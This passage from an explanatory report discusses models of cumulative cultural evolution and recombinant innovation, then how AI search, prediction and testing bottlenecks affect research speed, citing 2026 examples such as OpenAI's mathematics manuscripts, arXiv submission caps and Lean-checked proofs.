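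The two models differ so much because Kolodny and colleagues count tools, while Henrich measures skill in a single craft. Every new tool adds one to the count, but a craft improves only when someone beats the best existing practitioner. Weitzman's and Jones's models of growth differ for a similar reason.

### When learning takes a lifetime

In Henrich's model, a large enough population can improve a skill forever, because a complex version is no harder to copy than a simple one. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, makes the copying loss proportional to the skill already accumulated. If a is now the loss per unit of skill, progress stops when skill reaches

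b(0.577 + ln N) / a

With Mesoudi's values of 100 people, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the ceiling is about 1.3. A thousand times as many people would raise it only to about 3.0.

Mesoudi also simulated individuals who have to learn skills in a fixed order. Each has 1,000 units of effort per lifetime. Copying a skill takes 5 units, and each attempt to invent the next one takes 10. If half the attempts succeed, a member of the first generation can invent about 50 skills. In the second generation, copying these takes 250 units, which leaves enough to add about 38 more. The totals for the next two generations are about 116 and 137. The total can never pass 200, because copying 200 skills takes all 1,000 units.

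A larger population cannot raise this limit. Each skill in the sequence has 100 possible versions, and more people are more likely to find the best one. But adding people stops helping above about 100 if learners can pick the best version of each skill separately, or above about 1,000 if they copy everything from the most successful person. Halving the effort needed to copy a skill roughly doubles the number of skills a person can learn.

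The economist Benjamin Jones calls the growing amount that innovators must learn the burden of knowledge. According to Mesoudi, he studied Nobel Prize winners and major inventors and found that the age at which they were most likely to make a great advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. Nobel winners also came to receive their doctorates about four years later. Productivity after the age of 40 declined in the same way in both periods, so innovators started later but did not stay productive until a later age.

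Mathematics students learn concepts in roughly the order in which people discovered them. British children learn arithmetic at ages 5 to 7 and calculus at 16 to 18; arithmetic dates from about 2000 BC and calculus from the seventeenth century. In the sequence Mesoudi compiled, master's students get only as far as measure theory, which dates from around 1900.

But innovators do not have to learn everything that came before them. Modern students can ignore the Babylonians' base-60 numbers, and an engineer can put an atomic clock into a satellite without knowing how to build one. A technology tree can therefore have many more layers than any one person learns. The rising ages suggest that being able to skip material has reduced the burden of knowledge but not removed it.

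People can also divide the learning by specializing. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) models a population split into guilds, which might allow more complex technology but make it easier to lose. In Henrich's formula, for example, a skill with an a/b of 8 needs about 1,700 learners to break even, so a population of 10,000 can maintain it. If only a guild of 1,000 learns the skill, it gradually declines, unless the specialists' extra practice reduces the copying loss enough to compensate.

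### Keeping different lines alive

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, found a case where groups do better if their members can't all see each other's work, even if larger groups of learners do better in general. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes the experiment. At computers in Montpellier, 144 students tried to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. They worked individually but belonged to groups of six. The most effective cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B.

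Students in fully connected groups could always see everyone else's solutions, while those in partly connected groups saw only the solutions of some members. No one in the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with 58% in the partly connected ones, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). The article describes this as a percentage of members, but it may be a percentage of groups. If 12 of the 24 groups were partly connected, 58% would correspond to seven of them.

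Derex explained in ASU Now (2016) that students in fully connected groups copied successful solutions, which quickly made everyone's work similar. Such a group could follow the line leading to A or the one leading to B, but it tended not to keep both. To see why separation helps, suppose that each subset of a group settles on one of the two lines at random. A group with one subset never has both lines, a group with two has both half of the time, and a group with three has both three-quarters of the time.

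The subsets must still exchange results at some point, or nobody can combine A with B. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* cites modeling in which an intermediate number of connections worked best. It also describes the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with occasional contact. They use 32 of the medicinal plants covered in one study, but no individual knew all of them. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), which extends the model of Kolodny and colleagues to several populations, suggests that new contact between populations could have caused some of the bursts in the archaeological record.

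The result depends on the task. The students needed two separate discoveries, and full connection would probably work better for a problem with only one good approach. Suyama and Sato's larger groups could share every useful circuit without losing the alternatives, because the program kept solutions to many different needs.

Sharing everything can reduce the variety of solutions that real programmers produce. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 14 years of contests in which participants could copy one another's code. Performance rose within each contest, mostly through small changes to the current best entry. Successful small changes outnumbered successful large ones by 16 to 1. Over time, the entries became more alike as participants refined the leading solutions. Miu and colleagues had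 no partly connected contests for comparison, so they couldn't determine whether more separation would have produced better programs.

### The length of a generation

A generation has to learn a skill before the next one can copy it, so each generation is one round of copying. More learners increase the improvement per round but do not shorten the rounds.

Suppose 10,000 people in total learn the middle skill in Henrich's table. If they all learn at once, skill rises by about 2.8b. If they form five successive generations of 2,000, it rises by about 5.9b, because each generation builds on the best of the last. If they form 100 generations of 100, every generation loses skill. Once a population is safely above break-even, therefore, faster learning helps much more than extra learners. If training took five years instead of 25, a skill could be passed on five times as often.

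Learning can also require a sequence of steps. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), simulated people copy their most successful neighbor but can learn only one skill level at a time, even if the neighbor is many levels ahead. Each step uses up part of a limited budget. Someone who starts ten levels behind needs ten successful copying steps to catch up, and more neighbors would not reduce that number.

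A perfect record would remove the risk of decline, because every generation could learn from the best version ever made, even if the generation before had failed to match it. With an a/b of 7, a hundred learners would gain about 0.09b per generation instead of losing 1.8b, and a thousand would gain 0.7b instead of 0.5b. For a million learners the record would make almost no difference, because someone nearly always surpasses the previous best anyway. Written instructions are less reliable than a perfect record, since a description of how to straighten an arrow shaft leaves out much of what a maker learns by practice.

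Records can also make learning easier. Mesoudi gives printing and the internet as examples, and simulated what happens when copying and inventing take less effort as knowledge accumulates. Copying a skill takes 100 units of effort at first, so a person with 1,000 units can learn fewer than ten skills. If the effort falls to its minimum of one unit, the limit rises to about 1,000. In the simulations, knowledge grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off at the new limit.

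Copied software goes further, because a program can be copied in seconds with all its abilities intact. This removes the copying loss and nearly all of the learning time. But an exact copy is no better than the original, so a and b in Henrich's formula are both zero and skill stays the same. Someone still has to make and test variants, and the time this takes becomes the new length of a round. If developers start every variant from the same leading version, they also risk losing the separate lines of work that helped the partly connected students.

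## Artificial intelligence as the searcher

AI programs can now make and test many new variants themselves. In most of the models so far, they would count as more research effort, since a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. But AI can also change which combinations researchers know about and which they try first. Economists have built recombinant models around these two effects.

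### Wider knowledge and better choices

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, start with a stock of A ideas, of which each researcher can reach only A^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000. This is the burden of knowledge in mathematical form. The ideas within reach allow 2^(A^φ) combinations, and the number of discoveries per year is

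Ȧ = α × R^λ × (2^(θA^φ) − 1) / θ

R (the number of researchers), α and λ are the same as in Jones's equation for adding ingredients. The new term, θ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well researchers pick useful combinations from the huge number available. As θ approaches zero, the last factor approaches A^φ × ln 2, which turns the equation into Jones's.

AI can raise both φ and θ. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of BenchSci, which raises φ by searching millions of papers for compounds that worked in experiments. Atomwise raises θ by predicting which molecules might make good drugs. The following table gives the last factor for a stock of 100 ideas.

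| θ | φ = 0.5 (10 ideas within reach) | φ = 0.6 (16 ideas within reach) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 484 |

The two improvements reinforce each other. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies discoveries by 1.6 when θ is zero, and raising θ to 0.2 multiplies them by 2.2 when φ is 0.5. Doing both multiplies them by 5.8. Better prediction also makes teamwork more productive. If θ is 0.1 and two researchers each have 10 ideas, with none in common, the factor is 30 when they pool their knowledge and 20 in total when they work separately.

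If θ stayed above zero, growth would eventually explode. With θ at 0.1 and φ at 0.5, increasing the stock from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises yearly discoveries about a thousandfold, so the percentage growth rate rises tenfold. Agrawal and colleagues therefore assume that θ falls back towards zero as ideas accumulate, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. Long-run growth is then

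λ × population growth / (1 − φ)

Since θ does not appear in this formula, better prediction raises growth only temporarily, while better access to knowledge raises it permanently. With λ at 1 and population growth of 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ declines rather than deriving it. They say they find this assumption appealing partly because it avoids unbounded growth, which would break any reasonable growth model. That is a good reason to use it in a model, but it is not evidence about AI. The formula also ties the number of researchers, R, to population. If AI systems could do the whole job of a researcher, R could grow much faster than the population.

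### Ranking candidates before testing them

The 2019 equation leaves out the cost of tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, put that cost at the center of a model of prioritized search. A design can include or omit each of N elements, so there are 2ᴺ designs. A theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI system gives each design a probability of success. The innovator then follows a rule based on a 1979 paper by Weitzman:

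1. Rank the designs from most to least likely to succeed.
2. Test the one at the top, and stop if it works.
3. If it fails, test the next one.
4. Give up when the next test would cost more than its chance of success is worth.

Suppose 100 candidate molecules contain four successes on average, and a test costs 2% of the value of a success. Crude predictions give every molecule a 4% chance. Better predictions give ten molecules a 30% chance each and the other 90 about 1% each, which is too low to justify a test. If the results are independent, the two searches compare as follows.

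| | Crude predictions | Better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules worth testing | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of finding a success | 98% | 97% |
| Average number of tests | 25 | 3.2 |
| Average profit, as a share of the value of a success | 49% | 91% |

Better predictions hardly change the chance of success here, but they cut the number of tests by almost 90%. In Jones's model, researchers sort good recipes from bad ones at no cost, whereas here the sorting is imperfect and testing makes up for its errors.

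The innovator could also test several molecules at once. This is faster, but the innovator then pays for every test, including those that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. In the example, only eight of the ten molecules would be worth testing this way, and the average profit would fall from 91% to 78%. With profits discounted at 10% a year, testing molecules together is better than testing them one at a time only if a test takes more than about ten months.

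Agrawal and colleagues conclude that laboratories tend to settle into either slow parallel testing or fast sequential testing. They describe "self-driving" laboratories as an extreme case of fast sequential testing, in which an AI system proposes a candidate, a robot tests it, and the result improves the next prediction. It can even make sense to test an unlikely candidate if the result will greatly improve later predictions. But better predictions may bring little benefit if nobody invests in the capacity to test them. Labs with good predictions and quick tests also do more of their work in sequence, so the length of each test matters more to them.

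### Near or distant combinations

AI may also influence whether researchers combine similar ideas or very different ones. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. They make four main assumptions:

- Distant combinations succeed less often, but add more to knowledge when they do.
- AI performs a given share of research tasks more cheaply than people. It raises the chance of success at every distance, and raises it most for distant combinations.
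- A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it.
- A distant combination opens up more opportunities for other firms, which attracts competitors and shortens the monopoly.

With the paper's baseline values, success is 1.9 times as frequent under full automation as under no automation at a distance of 1, and 7.4 times as frequent at a distance of 3. This encourages firms to try more distant combinations. But cheaper and more productive research also brings in competitors, so a firm that makes a radical innovation has less time to profit from it. More automation can shorten the distance firms choose only if distant combinations open up extra opportunities for rivals.

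Bazzichi and colleagues simulate a baseline case and a second case in which distant combinations are more valuable, open up more opportunities, and attract competitors more easily. Solving the equations with their parameter values gives the following distances.

| Share of tasks that AI performs | Baseline | Stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Share at which distance peaks | 0.193 (at about 80%) | 0.152 (at about 25%) |
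| Nearly all | 0.191 | 0.036 |

In the baseline, the distance between the ideas firms combine nearly doubles and then falls by only about 1%, while the growth of knowledge rises from 0.3% to 1.7% a year, mainly because innovations become more frequent. In the second case, firms eventually combine much more similar ideas than they would without AI, and growth starts to fall once AI does more than about 70% of tasks. The result therefore depends on how quickly competitors can exploit a radical innovation, and that speed is an assumption in the simulations rather than a measured value.

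Firms also choose a shorter distance than would be best for society, at least when an innovation raises knowledge by less than 172%, as it does in both simulations. They ignore how the opportunities they open up will benefit later innovators and consumers. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection for innovators could encourage more radical research.

The economist Joshua Gans also finds that AI can either encourage or discourage ambitious research, but his models reverse the order. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, weak or moderate AI in these models makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists stay there, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them to explore further out. Under some conditions, each new discovery lies at the limit of what the AI can connect to existing knowledge. Knowledge then expands in equal steps, and doubling the AI's reach would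 halve the number of steps needed to cover the same distance.

The evidence so far is mixed. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, cites an analysis of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6% and follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22%. The difference in publication counts probably overstates the effect of AI, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have broadened the range of topics. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study which found that, after AlphaFold2, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures.

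### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics manuscripts comes close to an experiment with abundant research effort. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most problems got only one prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

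*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If each unsuccessful problem took as long, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 500 days of continuous work on one problem at a time. With enough computers to work on all the problems at once, they would take about three hours.

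The work divides well because mathematicians had already posed the questions and the model could try each one independently. In this respect the release resembles Romer's search through chemical mixtures. The problems also served as a list of needs, like the one Arthur and Polak wrote for their circuits. The release is strong evidence that AI can search widely, but much weaker evidence that it can build a long chain of new results. The 9% is also a poor guide to what more effort would achieve on the remaining problems, which are presumably harder on average.

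Evidence of depth would be a new theorem whose proof uses one of the October results, followed by another whose proof uses the new theorem. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". At three hours per result, a chain of 40 theorems would take five days, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A person or program would also have to choose intermediate theorems that further theorems can build on.

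In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Risi and colleagues had groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine items two at a time to make new ones, which they can then combine further. Groups whose members changed whom they shared information with did better than groups whose members were all connected all the time, much as in Derex and Boyd's experiment with students. The game is an imperfect test of discovery because lists of its combinations are available online, and the models may have seen them in training.

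### Who checks the results

More results also require more checking. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that the preprint server arXiv introduced a cap on submissions in October 2026. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, set the limit at two papers a month per submitter, so one submitter would need 30 years to post 722 manuscripts. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers.

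This is the scarcity of testing that Weitzman described. If the number of moderators had stayed the same while submissions doubled, they would have had half as much time for each paper. Moderators only screen papers, and an expert needs far longer to check a difficult proof. The cap rations the available time without adding to it. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

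Mathematicians can avoid part of this problem by having a computer check proofs. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that can be checked this way. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and decide whether the result matters, but they no longer have to check each step. OpenAI warns in its notes that results without such code may contain errors.

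Formal proofs are also useful for studying recombination because their code identifies every earlier theorem they use. Patents and citations do not list components as completely. Researchers could use formal proofs to measure the longest chain of new theorems directly.

### How long a round takes

Checking a formal proof or running tests on software can take seconds or minutes. In drug development, clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, according to Oettl. Chip design falls between the two. AI can arrange a circuit in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to manufacture the chip to find out how reliably it works.

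Faster thinking shortens the search for a candidate, but not the time it takes to test one. The table below assumes that the search takes a year in each field without AI, and that AI makes it a thousand times as fast.

| Example | Length of test | 40 rounds before | 40 rounds with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 minute | 40 years | 15 days |
| Chemical synthesis | 1 week | 41 years | 10 months |
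| Drug | 10 years | 440 years | 400 years |

More computing power can therefore speed up even a long chain of dependent steps if the tests are quick. If the tests are slow, AI has to either reduce the number of rounds by better predicting which candidate will work, or replace part of the test with a reliable simulation. Skipping tests soon becomes impractical unless the predictions are very good.

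Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. They write total productivity as the product of four numbers, one for each stage, and argue that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole. The conclusion is reasonable, but adding up the time each stage takes would represent a bottleneck better. If each stage takes 2.5 years out of ten, instant design still leaves 7.5 years. In their product, making design a hundred times as productive makes research a hundred times as productive, however slow testing is.

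In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every research task is essential. In his simplified version, each technological step needs twice as much work as the last, and the number of human inventors doubles every century, so each step takes a century. If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks every year, the people who did them move to the tasks that are left, and each step takes 23 years. Growth stays at that pace whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, and accelerates only when they do all of them. If each step then allows ten times as many robot inventors, successive steps take 100 years, 20 years, 4 years and less than a year.

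The difference between 99% and 100% would be much smaller if researchers could replace one task with another, for example by analyzing existing data more thoroughly instead of running a new experiment. The fully automated version also has no minimum time for a step. If some tests still took a year, the acceleration would stop at that limit, even with full automation.

AI research combines quick and slow tests. A program can check a code change in minutes, but training a large model to test an idea can take weeks or months and a great deal of computing power. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.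 If those changes took as long as before and the other 12% took no time, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. The true gain is probably larger, because AI also speeds up changes that a person steers. DeepMind attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts may be true. If improvements are becoming harder to find, AI could be contributing a lot just to keep progress at its old pace. Its contribution may also have grown between the two reports. But the October report is the better evidence on whether progress has sped up, because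 it rests on a measured trend, and more frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress.
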